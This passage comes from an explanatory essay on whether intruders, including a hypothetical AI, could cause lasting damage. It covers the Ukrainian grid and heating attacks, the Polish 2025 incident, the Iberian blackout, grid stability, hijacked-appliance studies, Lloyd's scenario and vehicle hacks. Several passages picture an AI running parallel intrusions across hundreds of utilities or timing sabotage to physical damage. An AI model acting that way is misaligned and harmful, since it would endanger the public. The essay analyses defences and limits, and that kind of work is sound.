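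Crews could still close the breakers by hand. The substations had manual controls from Soviet times, according to E&E News, an energy news service, and crews restored power within six hours. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited "the folks who got in trucks and knew where to go".

Two months after the blackout, in a February 2016 alert, CISA reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints. The attackers had damaged devices beyond repair, and a company without remote control needs workers at its substations to do what an operator could once do from a desk.

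E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because few of the country's consumers lost power and the outage was short, though they expect the affected companies saw it as serious. The exact scale is uncertain. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30 disconnected substations, but the usual figure for all three companies combined is at least 27, which E-ISAC and SANS consider too low. The American team that visited Ukraine relied on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence.

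The team also learned of intrusions at three other organisations, whose operations were not disrupted. The intruders may have chosen not to disrupt them, or may have found no way to do so.

### Industroyer and the blackout of 2016

In December 2016, attackers cut off power at a transmission substation in Kyiv, and part of the city lost electricity for about an hour. Transmission lines carry electricity at high voltage to local distribution networks, so losing one large substation can affect many neighbourhoods at once.

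This time the attackers apparently had software to open the breakers for them. *Industroyer* (2017), an analysis by the Slovak security firm ESET, describes malware that could operate substation switches and circuit breakers directly, using communication standards found in power systems around the world. ESET thought attackers could adapt it for other infrastructure, such as water and gas. The firm had not yet confirmed that the malware caused the blackout, though in another statement it called the malware "most probably involved".

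Langner expected Stuxnet to be followed by tools that contain some of the knowledge their users would otherwise need, and Industroyer is an early example. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper that calls the same malware CRASHOVERRIDE, describes it as the first malware to attack a power grid semi-autonomously. Its users would no longer need a person at each control screen. But the blackout it caused was shorter than the one that people had caused by hand a year earlier, and the paper calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" compared with what the malware could have done.

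Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos, argued in 2019 that the blackout was only the first stage of an attempt to damage the grid's equipment. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* explains his reasoning. The malware included a tool for disabling protective relays. If the relays were disabled when operators restored the power, a surge could damage transmission equipment, and the outage might last for months.

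If the plan had worked, the operators would have put their own equipment at risk by restoring power quickly. Manual operation protects a grid only if operators know which protections still work. Checking the relays before closing the breakers would have slowed the recovery but reduced the risk.

The attempt failed because mistakes in the code kept the tool from disabling the relays. The attackers also reached fewer of the substation's control systems than they had intended. Slowik doubts that the attack would necessarily have damaged anything if the code had worked, because other protections could have acted. He infers the attackers' intentions from what the malware tried to do. They might instead have wanted only a longer blackout, because disabling a relay also gives operators another device to repair.

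Of all the cyberattacks on Ukraine, this one gives the most reason to think a more capable attacker would do better. A better programmer, or an AI that tested its code thoroughly, might have avoided the mistakes. Either would still have needed to know what other protections the substation had.

### Two attacks during the invasion

In April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to cut power with a new version of Industroyer. Nobody knows how long the blackout would have lasted. The case shows that defenders can find an intruder before the final commands take effect, although in 2015 they missed the attackers' nine months of preparation.

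Six months later, Sandworm succeeded. The security firm Mandiant investigated the attack. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) report that the intruders had entered the victim's network by June 2022 and may have had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. They may have needed only two months to develop their method, which used functions already built into the control software, an old version that its maker no longer supported. On 10 October the intruders probably used the software to open circuit breakers, though Mandiant could not recover the commands.

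The outage coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine, including in the victim's city. Proska and colleagues found too little evidence to link the outage to the strikes, though they think the attackers may have been ready about three weeks earlier and waited for the right moment. Two days after the blackout, the intruders erased computers in the victim's office network but not the SCADA system. They had already tried to remove their traces from the SCADA system, so it would have made more sense to erase it too. Different teams may have failed to coordinate.

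Mandiant did not say how many customers lost power, or how the operators restored it. SC Media's *Ukraine's power grid targeted by Sandworm hackers last year* reports that the outage lasted less than a day and that John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, thinks its purpose was psychological. Missiles hit the same city that day, so it would be very hard to separate the blackout's effect on the public from that of the missiles.

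### Heating in Lviv

Late on 22 January 2024, during sub-zero weather, intruders attacked Lvivteploenergo, which supplies heat to the western city of Lviv. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report for Dragos, says the intruders may have entered the company's network nine months earlier. Poor network segmentation then let them reach the heating controllers. They made the controllers report false measurements, which caused the heating to run incorrectly, and installed older software without the monitoring functions the company relied on. They did not try to destroy the controllers.

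Sources disagree on how many homes were affected. Graham and colleagues say the facility supplied over 600 apartment buildings, but The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* cites Ukraine's security service as saying that the attack affected more than 600 households. The larger estimate is more plausible. LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024) reports that 324 heating points shut down in Sykhiv, a district of around 100,000 people according to The Record. If only 600 households had been affected, there would have been fewer than two for each heating point.

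The length of the outage is also unclear. Dragos says that repairs took almost two days and describes a two-day loss of heating, but local officials reported faster progress. Kraevskaya's *Heat supply restored in Lviv's Sykhiv district after suspected hacker attack* quotes the mayor the day after the failure, when heating was returning and the company had restored 30% of the hot water supply. UNN's later report, *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored*, says that almost all the district's homes had both by morning. Many residents may therefore have had heat again well before engineers finished the repairs.

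FrostyGoop, the malware that Dragos connects to the attack, sends commands in an industrial protocol that dates from 1979 and is still common in most industries. Dragos found over 46,000 internet-exposed devices that use this protocol, and warns that the malware could disrupt many kinds of plant. Attackers would still need to know how each plant's process works. Dragos sells the monitoring products it recommends against this threat.

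Dragos is fairly sure that the attackers used FrostyGoop in Lviv, though its *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* says only that they "likely" did. The firm did not attribute the attack to any group. Before the heating failed, the intruders had connected the heating company's network to internet addresses in Moscow.

### Why crews could restore power by hand

The 2015 attackers had disabled remote control, but the breakers and lines still worked, so crews could restore power without repairing any computers. Robert Lee, who co-wrote the E-ISAC and SANS report, explains in Andy Greenberg's book about the Russian hackers, *Sandworm* (2019), that Ukrainian utilities were used to blackouts from ordinary equipment failures. The utilities kept fleets of trucks ready to take workers to the substations.

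The time this takes depends on the number of sites and crews. Suppose a utility has ten crews and each needs an hour to reach a substation, check it and close its breakers. They could restore 30 substations in three hours, but 300 would take them 30 hours. If the utility had halved its crews because it relied on remote control, restoring all 300 would take 60 hours. An attacker might gain more from reaching additional substations than from spending months on ways to damage each one's communications.

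Lee argues that American utilities are less prepared to recover by hand because they rely more on automation and have less practice. "Taking down the American grid would be harder than Ukraine," he told Greenberg. "Keeping it down might be easier." He could be right on both points, but nobody has tested either in a real attack. Older equipment helps only if a utility maintains it and has people who know how to use it.

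A highly automated utility need not recover more slowly if it keeps manual switches, stores spare communications devices and practises working without its screens. E-ISAC and SANS recommend that utilities arrange to borrow staff and equipment from one another after an attack, and prepare to run parts of the grid separately while they repair the rest. Borrowing works best when neighbouring utilities are not also under attack.

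Closing breakers by hand is also easier than running a grid by hand for weeks. Operators must balance electricity supply and demand, and without remote readings they have to get information from people at the substations. A utility that ends a blackout quickly can still have trouble with the next storm or equipment failure.

### Malware and missiles against the same grid

Russia has also attacked Ukraine's energy system with missiles and drones. Some strikes hit substations and their large transformers, which step voltage up or down. Others hit factories that made replacement equipment, and the connections between Ukraine's grid and the rest of Europe. A worker can close an open breaker in minutes, but a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced, and there may be no spare.

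According to The Record, Russian attacks had cost Ukraine's energy sector $56 billion by mid-2024, and the country had scheduled power cuts of up to six hours several times a day. The $56 billion includes cyberattacks, but they can account for very little of it if their known effects lasted hours or, at most, about two days.

The 2015 blackout cut off 225,000 customers for no more than six hours. If the same customers had two six-hour scheduled cuts every day, they would lose at least 14 times as much supply in a week. People can plan around scheduled cuts, but the cuts continue for as long as the grid lacks equipment.

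In January 2026, people in Kyiv were still living without heat or power in sub-zero weather. Emergency services put up tents where residents could get warm. NPR's *Ukrainians are sharing hacks online on how to survive winter power cuts* (2026) reports that people without portable gas heaters were buying firebricks to warm a room by a few degrees. NPR's Kyiv office had batteries and a diesel generator, but its staff still needed blankets and hot water bottles.

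The severe and lasting damage in Ukraine came from weapons that an AI with only network access would not have. The comparison does not prove that malware cannot do as much damage, because a government that can fire a missile at a transformer has less reason to spend months looking for a way to destroy it with software. However, missiles cost far more than a few months of work by a small team of hackers.

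Cyberattacks might still make physical strikes worse. In the spring of 2024, Sandworm targeted nearly 20 Ukrainian energy facilities, and The Record suggests the purpose may have been to increase the effect of missiles and drones. Operators who could not see the state of their grid would struggle to route power around a destroyed substation. An AI could exploit damage from a war or storm in the same way, though it would have to wait for that damage to occur.

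### Almost nine years of attacks

The attackers learned to work more quickly in the almost nine years between the first emails to Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and the loss of heating in Lviv. The 2015 operation took about nine months from the first emails to the blackout, while the intruders of October 2022 may have needed only two months to develop their method.

They also attempted less in each attack. Proska and colleagues note that in 2015 and 2016 the attackers combined power cuts with several other kinds of sabotage, such as disabling communications devices. The 2022 version of Industroyer lacked the original's ability to erase files, and the October attackers only sent commands to the control system and later erased office computers. Mandiant thinks this reflects the faster pace of wartime operations and what Russia's military intelligence wanted from them. The political scientist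 Lennart Maschmeyer similarly finds that, across attacks on Ukraine, faster operations tend to produce weaker or less controllable effects.

None of these attacks is known to have destroyed a generator or a large transformer. Longer access did not reliably produce longer outages. The attackers spent about nine months preparing the 2015 blackout, but customers had power again the same evening.

Soon after the 2015 blackout, David Inserra of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in WORLD's *Cyberattack in Ukraine exposes U.S. power grid vulnerabilities* that attackers prefer not to reveal their best methods. This is a reasonable explanation for why the 2015 attack was limited. It is less convincing after 2022, when Russia was already bombing substations and had little reason to spare them from malware. Russia might still have been saving some methods for a war with a stronger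 opponent.

Ukraine's defenders also had advantages that another country might lack. They knew Russia's methods and were used to working by hand when their screens showed only part of the grid. American investigators helped them after the 2015 attack, and the British government paid for Mandiant's work in 2022. A utility facing its first attack without such help might take days to do what Ukrainian crews did in hours. But it might have newer equipment and better network segmentation, so Ukraine's outages don't show how long another country's would last.

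An AI could increase the number of targets more than the damage at each one, because its copies could study hundreds of companies and act in the same minute. But each extra intrusion would give defenders another chance to discover the plan, and E-ISAC and SANS stress that a long operation creates many such chances. If the plan stayed secret, crews might have to visit thousands of substations, and neighbouring utilities would have no crews to lend.

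## Whether an intrusion can bring down a whole power grid

An attacker could black out a whole country without opening the breakers at every substation if a failure in one place spread to the rest. Engineers call this a cascade, in which each failure overloads or disconnects more equipment. A cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in April 2025. No cyberattack is known to have caused one. Operators build grids to prevent cascades, so an intruder would first have to defeat or exhaust those protections.

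### Supply, demand and frequency

Grids store very little electricity compared with what they carry, so generators must produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. In a conventional power station, steam, gas or water turns a heavy rotor, and all the rotors on a grid turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America.

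If a power station fails, the remaining ones suddenly have to supply more than they are producing. The extra energy comes out of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid. The heavier and faster the rotors, the more slowly it falls. Engineers call this resistance to change inertia, and a textbook formula gives the initial rate:

rate of frequency change = nominal frequency × lost power / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

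The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the system's full output. Suppose a 50 Hz system of 300 GW, about the size of continental Europe's, has an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Continental Europe's operators plan for the sudden loss of 3 GW, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. The formula gives 50 × 3 / (2 × 4 × 300), or about 0.06 Hz per second.

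At that rate the frequency would take 16 seconds to fall by one hertz. Operators keep reserves, mostly generators running below full output, that start producing more power within seconds and stop the fall well before then. Slower controls return the frequency to 50 Hz over the following minutes. The small British generator that went offline in July 2026 had no noticeable effect on the grid because operators plan for losses many times larger.

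If an attacker removed 30 GW at once, the frequency would fall ten times as fast, dropping 1 Hz in the first 1.6 seconds, before much of the reserve could respond. Losing 3 GW from a 30 GW grid would have the same effect. Large connected grids are therefore harder to destabilize than small ones, and a grid that breaks into pieces loses some of this protection.

If reserves can't stop the frequency from falling, relays disconnect blocks of customers so that the rest can keep power. This is called load shedding. Operators choose the blocks in advance, avoiding hospitals and other critical users. If the frequency falls further, relays disconnect the generators, because running too slowly can damage them. Losing generators leaves the grid even shorter of power, so load shedding has to stop the fall before that point.

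### How a cascade starts

A cascade can also start on the power lines. Operators can't choose which line electricity flows down. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, in proportions set by the physics of the circuit. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree. A relay may disconnect it before then, which shifts its power to lines already carrying more than usual. The region can lose power even if every relay works correctly.

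Voltage also has to stay within limits, because relays disconnect equipment when it is too high or too low. Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Too little reactive power can make the voltage collapse, and too much can raise it.

Operators of high-voltage transmission grids follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep serving its customers after losing any one generator, line or transformer. Local distribution networks, which the attackers in Ukraine hit in 2015, usually have no spare routes, so they are easier to black out, but the outage stays local.

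The N-1 rule is a good defence against accidents, which mostly happen one at a time, but an intruder could try to cause dozens of failures in the same minute. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick write in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that the industry has not prioritised such large events because they are very unlikely and preparing for them costs more than responding to them.

### Hijacked air conditioners

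Huang and colleagues were responding to *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), which described an attack that would bypass the power companies' control systems. An attacker would take over hundreds of thousands of internet-connected air conditioners and water heaters and switch them all on at once. Power companies predict demand from the weather and past behaviour, so they would not expect the jump.

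The idea built on Mirai, a network of about 600,000 hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices that attackers used to overwhelm websites in 2016. Soltan and colleagues calculated what a similar network of appliances that each draw a kilowatt or more could do to a grid. In their most alarming result, a 1% rise in demand was enough to start a cascade of failures in a model of Poland's grid at its summer 2008 peak. An attacker would have needed about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise, or one for every 67 Polish households.

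Huang and colleagues ran similar attacks on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Their simulation included load shedding, the relays that protect generators and lines, and the time each relay takes to act.

| Sudden rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Polish grid of 2008: 263 lines fail and 86% of demand goes unserved. Polish grid of 2004: one line fails, with no outage | Frequency falls from 60 to 59.875 Hz, and no protection needs to act |
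| 10% | Polish grid of 2004: 11 lines fail and 46% of demand goes unserved | Relays shed 5% of demand, and the grid stabilises |
| 30% | Small model of the western US grid: every generator disconnects | Relays shed up to 25% of demand, and no generator disconnects |

The two teams used different grids, which may account for part of the gap. The Polish results alone show how much the state of the grid matters, since the 2008 lines were already carrying a larger share of their capacity than the 2004 lines. But how a study models protection also matters a great deal. Soltan and colleagues removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity, but real lines can run above their rating for a while, and operators sometimes use this in an emergency.

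Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise could cause a cascade. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2.7 GW in reserve in case it loses two nuclear units together, whereas 1% of its peak demand was only 0.7 GW. They suspect that the Polish model did not satisfy the N-1 rule even before the attack.

Soltan and colleagues had conceded much of this in their paper. They used public data that might not match real grids, and they had not fully modelled load shedding, so the cascades they found might be the worst case. They also noted that many air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which would give reserves time to respond. An attack on a grid also needs appliances connected to that grid, whereas Mirai could use devices anywhere in the world.

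The larger attacks would also require a very large number of appliances. On the grid that Huang and colleagues modelled, a 10% rise in demand would take more than eight million air conditioners, and a 30% rise about 24 million. Soltan and colleagues estimated that all the homes with smart thermostats in North America in 2018 could give an attacker control of about 35 GW, or 7% of peak winter demand in the United States. That total has probably grown a lot since then, and connected electric cars add to it.

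Huang and colleagues have the stronger case on whether such an attack would cause total collapse, though outsiders can't check their model because the grid's operator required them to keep its details secret. Their results are less reassuring about partial outages. Shedding 25% of demand on that grid would cut off about 20 GW, far more than any cyberattack has interrupted. In the same simulation, the frequencies in different regions diverged, and they found that the strongest attacks could split the grid into islands, each easier to destabilize than the whole.

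They also tested a sudden 30% drop in demand. Protection systems disconnected generators supplying a quarter of the grid's power, and the remaining generators then settled close to 60 Hz. Repeated attacks might eventually leave no customers available for load shedding, but each round of shedding would also cut power to some of the hijacked appliances.

Grid operators could make the attack harder still. In a later paper, Soltan and colleagues calculated how to run generators so that no line would overload if an attacker changed demand by up to 8% anywhere on the grid. On a small model of New England's grid, this raised operating costs by 2% to 6%, depending on the method.

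### Thirty wind and solar farms in Poland

The closest real case to an attack on many generators at once happened in Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. Intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because the intruders' only aim was destruction.

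The intruders damaged the controllers that the distribution companies use to monitor and manage each wind and solar farm. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. In two cases the intruders also disabled protective relays. The turbines and panels kept generating throughout, and Poland's transmission grid operator reported no effect on the grid's stability.

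The larger of the two heat plants supplies nearly half a million customers. Months before the December attack, intruders stole passwords from its network and looked for the industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people came back in December. The December intruders tried to erase the company's computers, but its security software detected and blocked the attempt. At the smaller plant, intruders stopped the steam turbine, but no customer lost heat or power.

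The power stayed on partly because the intruders broke communications equipment and not generating equipment, and a wind turbine can run without a link to the distribution company. CERT Polska warns that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation too, but analyses found that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. Continental Europe plans for a loss of 3 GW on its shared grid, which Poland can draw on, and the 30 farms would have to produce an average of 100 MW each to reach that figure.

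Nothing in CERT Polska's technical findings supports the claim that a national blackout was close. In mid-January 2026, about two weeks before CERT Polska published them, Poland's digital affairs minister said that the country had narrowly avoided a large-scale blackout, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026). CERT Polska's estimate covers only the wind and solar farms, so the minister may also have been counting the heat plants, or attacks that might have followed.

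The Record reports that in July 2026 officials formally attributed the December attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service, though CERT Polska did not name a culprit for the attack on the smaller heat plant. If the attribution is right, a capable state with months of access attacked dozens of energy sites on the same winter day, and no household lost power. It may not have been trying to black out the country, since an attacker with that aim would have had little reason to leave the turbines running.

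### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

A whole grid can collapse without any attack, as happened shortly after 12:30 on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most significant event on Europe's power system in over two decades. The cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off roughly 31.5 GW of demand, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

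An expert panel appointed by the association blamed a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid drops in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain (ENTSO-E, 2026). The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel considered the system's inability to control high voltage a key factor.

When voltage rises too high, generators disconnect to protect themselves. If a generator was absorbing reactive power, its disconnection raises the voltage further, which can make more generators disconnect. Spare generating capacity does little to prevent this. The calculation that the continental grid can lose 3 GW without serious trouble covers only frequency, so a grid that passes that test can still fail because of its voltage.

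The blackout shows that a modern European grid can fail completely, but it is less clear whether an intruder could cause such a failure. Forty-nine experts took almost 11 months to publish a full explanation of how the causes had combined, and an attacker planning a blackout would need to understand a similar combination in advance. But the operators, who knew their grid far better than any outsider, did not see the collapse coming in time to prevent it. An intruder who disturbed an already vulnerable grid might therefore cause far more damage than intended, as may have happened at the German steel mill.

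### Restarting a dead grid

Power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. After a total blackout, operators therefore have to perform a black start, in which they first run stations that can start without outside power, often hydroelectric ones, or import power from a neighbouring grid. They use this power to energise a few lines and start larger stations, then reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand never exceeds supply.

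Hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco helped Spain and Portugal restore power, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Digital Substation reports that restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Huang and colleagues had expected a black start to take several days. Iberia recovered faster, but its neighbours had power to spare and its own equipment was mostly intact.

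A grid is unusually fragile while it restarts. Suppose operators have 1 GW of generation running at 50 Hz, with the same inertia constant of 4 seconds, and demand unexpectedly jumps by 0.1 GW. The frequency would begin to fall at about 0.6 Hz per second, ten times as fast as if the whole continental grid had lost 3 GW of generation. Soltan and colleagues found in simulation that hijacked appliances could disrupt a restart by suddenly increasing demand.

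An intruder who was still inside the control systems might also interfere with the restart. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant recovered despite this risk, but restarting a country's grid involves many more people and sites. Operators who distrusted their screens would have to coordinate much of the work by telephone. A malicious blackout as wide as Iberia's could easily last longer than 16 hours, even if the attacker broke nothing.

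### Lloyd's and the fifty generators

The best-known scenario for a longer blackout is in *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's, written with the University of Cambridge. In the scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, starting a cascade that cuts off power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC. Half of the affected area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City are without it for up to two weeks. The American economy loses $243 billion over five years, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

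Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but technologically possible, and says it is not a prediction. It was meant to help insurers identify which policies would have to pay out. Its cost estimates assume that the attack works, so they are not evidence that it would.

To get that far, the attackers need to be lucky many times. They spend months researching the grid and get malware into more than 100 sites, where it stays for many more months. A few companies notice strange traffic, but they mistake it for a fault, clean the affected machines and don't warn one another. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 also stayed hidden for months, but in only a handful of companies.

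The scenario accounts for protective relays, which make the attack unworkable in 57% of the infected control rooms. Only about 10% of generators turn out to be vulnerable. The outcome depends largely on these figures. In the extreme version, the vulnerable share doubles to 20%, the number of damaged generators doubles to 100, and the time needed to restore 90% of the power rises from two weeks to four. If the scenario assumed that relays or other devices would protect nearly every generator, the same malware would cause a much smaller blackout.

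The attack also has to work on 50 generators in quick succession. It resembles the Aurora test, in which engineers wrecked a single generator that they had chosen and studied. A team that had rehearsed on only one of the 50 should expect to fail on some of the others, and the first few wrecked generators would give other operators a reason to disconnect theirs.

That response would protect the machines but lengthen the blackout. Much of the delay in the scenario comes from owners keeping undamaged generators off until they understand what happened to the others. This is the most realistic part of the scenario, since pipeline companies have already shut down working equipment after attacks on their computers. If engineers could quickly fit each generator with protection that the malware could not alter, owners might reconnect them well before investigators had traced every infection, which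 would shorten the outage.

An attacker more capable than the one in the scenario, such as an AI working on hundreds of companies in parallel, might well infect more control rooms. But better hacking would help it against relays only if it could reach them over a network and reprogram them.

### Many owners, fewer suppliers

Equipment varies between companies, which makes it harder to attack many of them at once, as the intruders found in Ukraine in 2015. In Poland, a password that differed from the others was sometimes enough to protect an operator's computer at a wind or solar farm. The intruders tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

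But the equipment at the Polish farms varied far less than the number of farms suggests. CERT Polska found the same few products at many sites, often still with their factory passwords, and says the industry commonly reuses accounts across sites. The intruders automated at least part of the destruction. An AI could also write and test a separate tool for each product, so varied equipment would slow it down less than it slows a human team.

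An intruder can also move from one owner's network to another's through the connections between them. Polish distribution companies require farms to communicate with them through a restricted link, which makes it harder to attack the companies' own networks from a farm. The intruders still got from a wind farm to the smaller heat plant, because both had equipment on a private mobile network managed by a distribution company. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) says that the misconfiguration that allowed this was common in Poland and, as far as the team knows, is widespread in other countries.

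Solar power is also concentrating control. Panels produce direct current, which a device called an inverter converts into alternating current for the grid. Manufacturers often stay remotely connected to the inverters they have sold so they can monitor them and update their software. Someone who took over a large manufacturer's system might be able to switch off inverters belonging to hundreds of thousands of owners, even if none of those owners had made a mistake.

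On a sunny afternoon, 600,000 home inverters running at their full power of 5 kW each supply 3 GW. If they all stopped at once, reserves should be able to cover the loss, because continental Europe plans for one of that size. Losing the inverters of two or three manufacturers together could exceed that amount. An attacker could also use inverters to disturb the voltage, which the frequency calculation leaves out.

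Replacing conventional power stations with solar and wind also reduces inertia, because most inverters have no heavy rotor behind them. If the inertia constant in the earlier example fell from 4 seconds to 2, the same 3 GW loss would lower the frequency twice as fast, at about 0.12 Hz per second. Operators can compensate with fast-responding batteries and flywheels, which Soltan and colleagues recommend as a defence. But batteries also connect through inverters, so owners would need to protect them from the same kind of attack.

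### Damaged transformers

A grid with intact equipment can recover from even a total blackout in hours or days. Recovery is slower if the attack ruins large transformers. The biggest weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order for a particular substation. A buyer may wait a year or more for a new one, and several years when demand is high. Utilities keep few spares, and a spare from one substation may not fit another.

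No cyberattack is known to have destroyed a large transformer, though the intruders in Kyiv in 2016 may have hoped to damage transmission equipment. An ordinary overload heats a large transformer's metal and oil slowly, so operators have a chance to notice. Many large transformers also have a mechanical detector that reacts to gas from overheated oil. An electrical fault can do damage much faster, so a transformer depends on its relays for protection against faults.

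Under the N-1 rule, a grid should be able to lose one transformer without cutting anybody off. Losing several in the same region could leave that region short of capacity for months. Engineers would bring in less essential transformers from elsewhere, run the surviving ones harder and reroute power where they could. Customers would probably get electricity in turns, as Ukrainians did after missiles and drones hit their substations.

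## Taking over vehicles and robots

Vehicles can move people and goods, and robots can weld, lift and sort, so they are the best candidates for operation, in which an intruder makes seized machines do useful work. A seized substation can switch power on or off but can't carry or build anything. Most vehicles and robots still need people to load, charge and repair them, though, and security researchers have mostly shown how to stop them, misdirect them or spy through them.

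### The Jeep on the highway

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while the journalist Andy Greenberg, who had agreed to the test, drove it along a highway in St. Louis. From a house about ten miles away, they turned on the wipers and the radio, then disengaged the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Later, in an empty car park, they disabled the brakes and the Jeep rolled into a ditch.

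Within days, Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles to install new software. The recall covered several brands because they shared an internet-connected entertainment system, which CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015) had identified as the source of the problem. According to *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars Over Hacking*, the company had already repaired the network that connected the cars, so the researchers' method no longer worked. This protected every owner before any of them installed the software. Fortune (2015) reports that the company recalled another 7,810 vehicles in September and knew of no injuries from the flaw.

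Even Miller and Valasek could not have driven the Jeep away, because they could turn its steering wheel only when it was in reverse and had no view of the road. To drive a car remotely, an intruder needs steering, throttle and brakes that all accept electronic commands at road speed, as well as live video or some other way to see. Many cars on the road lack at least one of these.

Delay makes remote driving harder still. If the video and the commands take half a second in total, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres before the intruder can make it respond to a braking lorry. A driver on board can also brake, steer or switch off the engine, unless the intruder has disabled those controls. Newer cars that can steer and brake by themselves have more of the equipment a remote driver would need.

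### Stalled cars in Manhattan

A disabled car can still block a road. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) simulated hackers suddenly disabling many cars at once. Each simulated car kept its distance from the one in front and changed lanes when this helped it and its neighbours. After 100 seconds of driving, the researchers stopped randomly chosen cars where they were.

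On a three-lane road, all traffic stopped in about 85% of the runs. This is not a forecast, because the researchers tried every share of disabled cars from none to all. The useful result is the reason the traffic stopped. Disabled cars happened to line up across all the lanes, leaving no gap for the others. An ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle, but a complete barrier forms the moment the cars stop. The chance of such a barrier is:

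chance of a blocked road = 1 − (1 − p^(lanes − 1))^(n^lanes)

Here n is the number of disabled cars in each lane, and p is the chance that two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes are too close together for another car to pass between them. On a road of length L, p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L), where s is 14 metres, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. On one kilometre of two-lane road with six disabled cars in each lane, p is about 0.028. There are 36 pairs of cars that could form a barrier, and the chance that at least one pair does is about 64%. A third lane lowers this to about 15%, because three cars then have to line up.

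Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to the streets of Manhattan. With fewer than about ten disabled cars per kilometre of lane, people almost anywhere on the island could still reach a hospital or fire station. At about 13, the street network split into separate pieces, and above about 20 hardly any road remained open. Thirteen cars per kilometre is roughly 10% of what the streets can hold, or 30% of the vehicles in moderate traffic. Smaller attacks could still close most of the roads in a neighbourhood. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars spread across Manhattan closed over 70% of those just south of Central Park.

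Each of the four largest manufacturers accounted for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that a rush-hour attack on one of the four would have a more than 40% chance of splitting up the city, and an attack on two would have a more than 95% chance. These estimates were probably too high for 2019, because they count all of a manufacturer's cars, including old ones with no internet connection, and assume that one attack would work on every model. They become more plausible as owners replace their old cars.

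The model covers only the immediate aftermath, before anyone clears the streets. Suppose an attack stops 10,000 cars, and 200 tow trucks can each remove two an hour. Clearing them would take 25 hours, or longer if the trucks got stuck in the same traffic. People could die because ambulances and fire engines couldn't reach them. But even a successful attack would disrupt traffic without letting the attacker drive any of the cars.

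### Driverless fleets and software updates

A driverless taxi does not have the Jeep's main limitations. It has cameras and other sensors, its software can steer, accelerate and brake with nobody inside, and it gets its destinations from the company's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could send false destinations, and the car would drive itself there. In September 2022, attackers did something similar to taxis with human drivers, using false orders to send dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow, which caused a traffic jam.

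Using a driverless fleet for long would be harder. The cars' software would still avoid obstacles and stay within its mapped area, unless the intruder replaced it too. Company staff could order the cars to stop, and most cars need a person to plug them in and load any cargo. Stopping a fleet would be much easier. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked traffic by stopping at intersections where the lights had gone out, although no one had hacked them.

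Many carmakers can now update their cars' software wirelessly, whereas in 2015 Jeep owners had to install updates from a USB stick or go to a dealer. Wireless updates let a maker fix a flaw across its fleet much faster, but an intruder who took over the update system might alter the whole fleet just as fast. A well-designed car checks a cryptographic signature before accepting an update, so the intruder would need the maker's signing key or a way to get malicious software signed.

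Makers can also limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. In November 2023, the electric-car maker Rivian sent out an update with the wrong security certificate. The update disabled the central screens of some cars, though people could still drive them. Rivian stopped the release after it had reached only a small share of its fleet.

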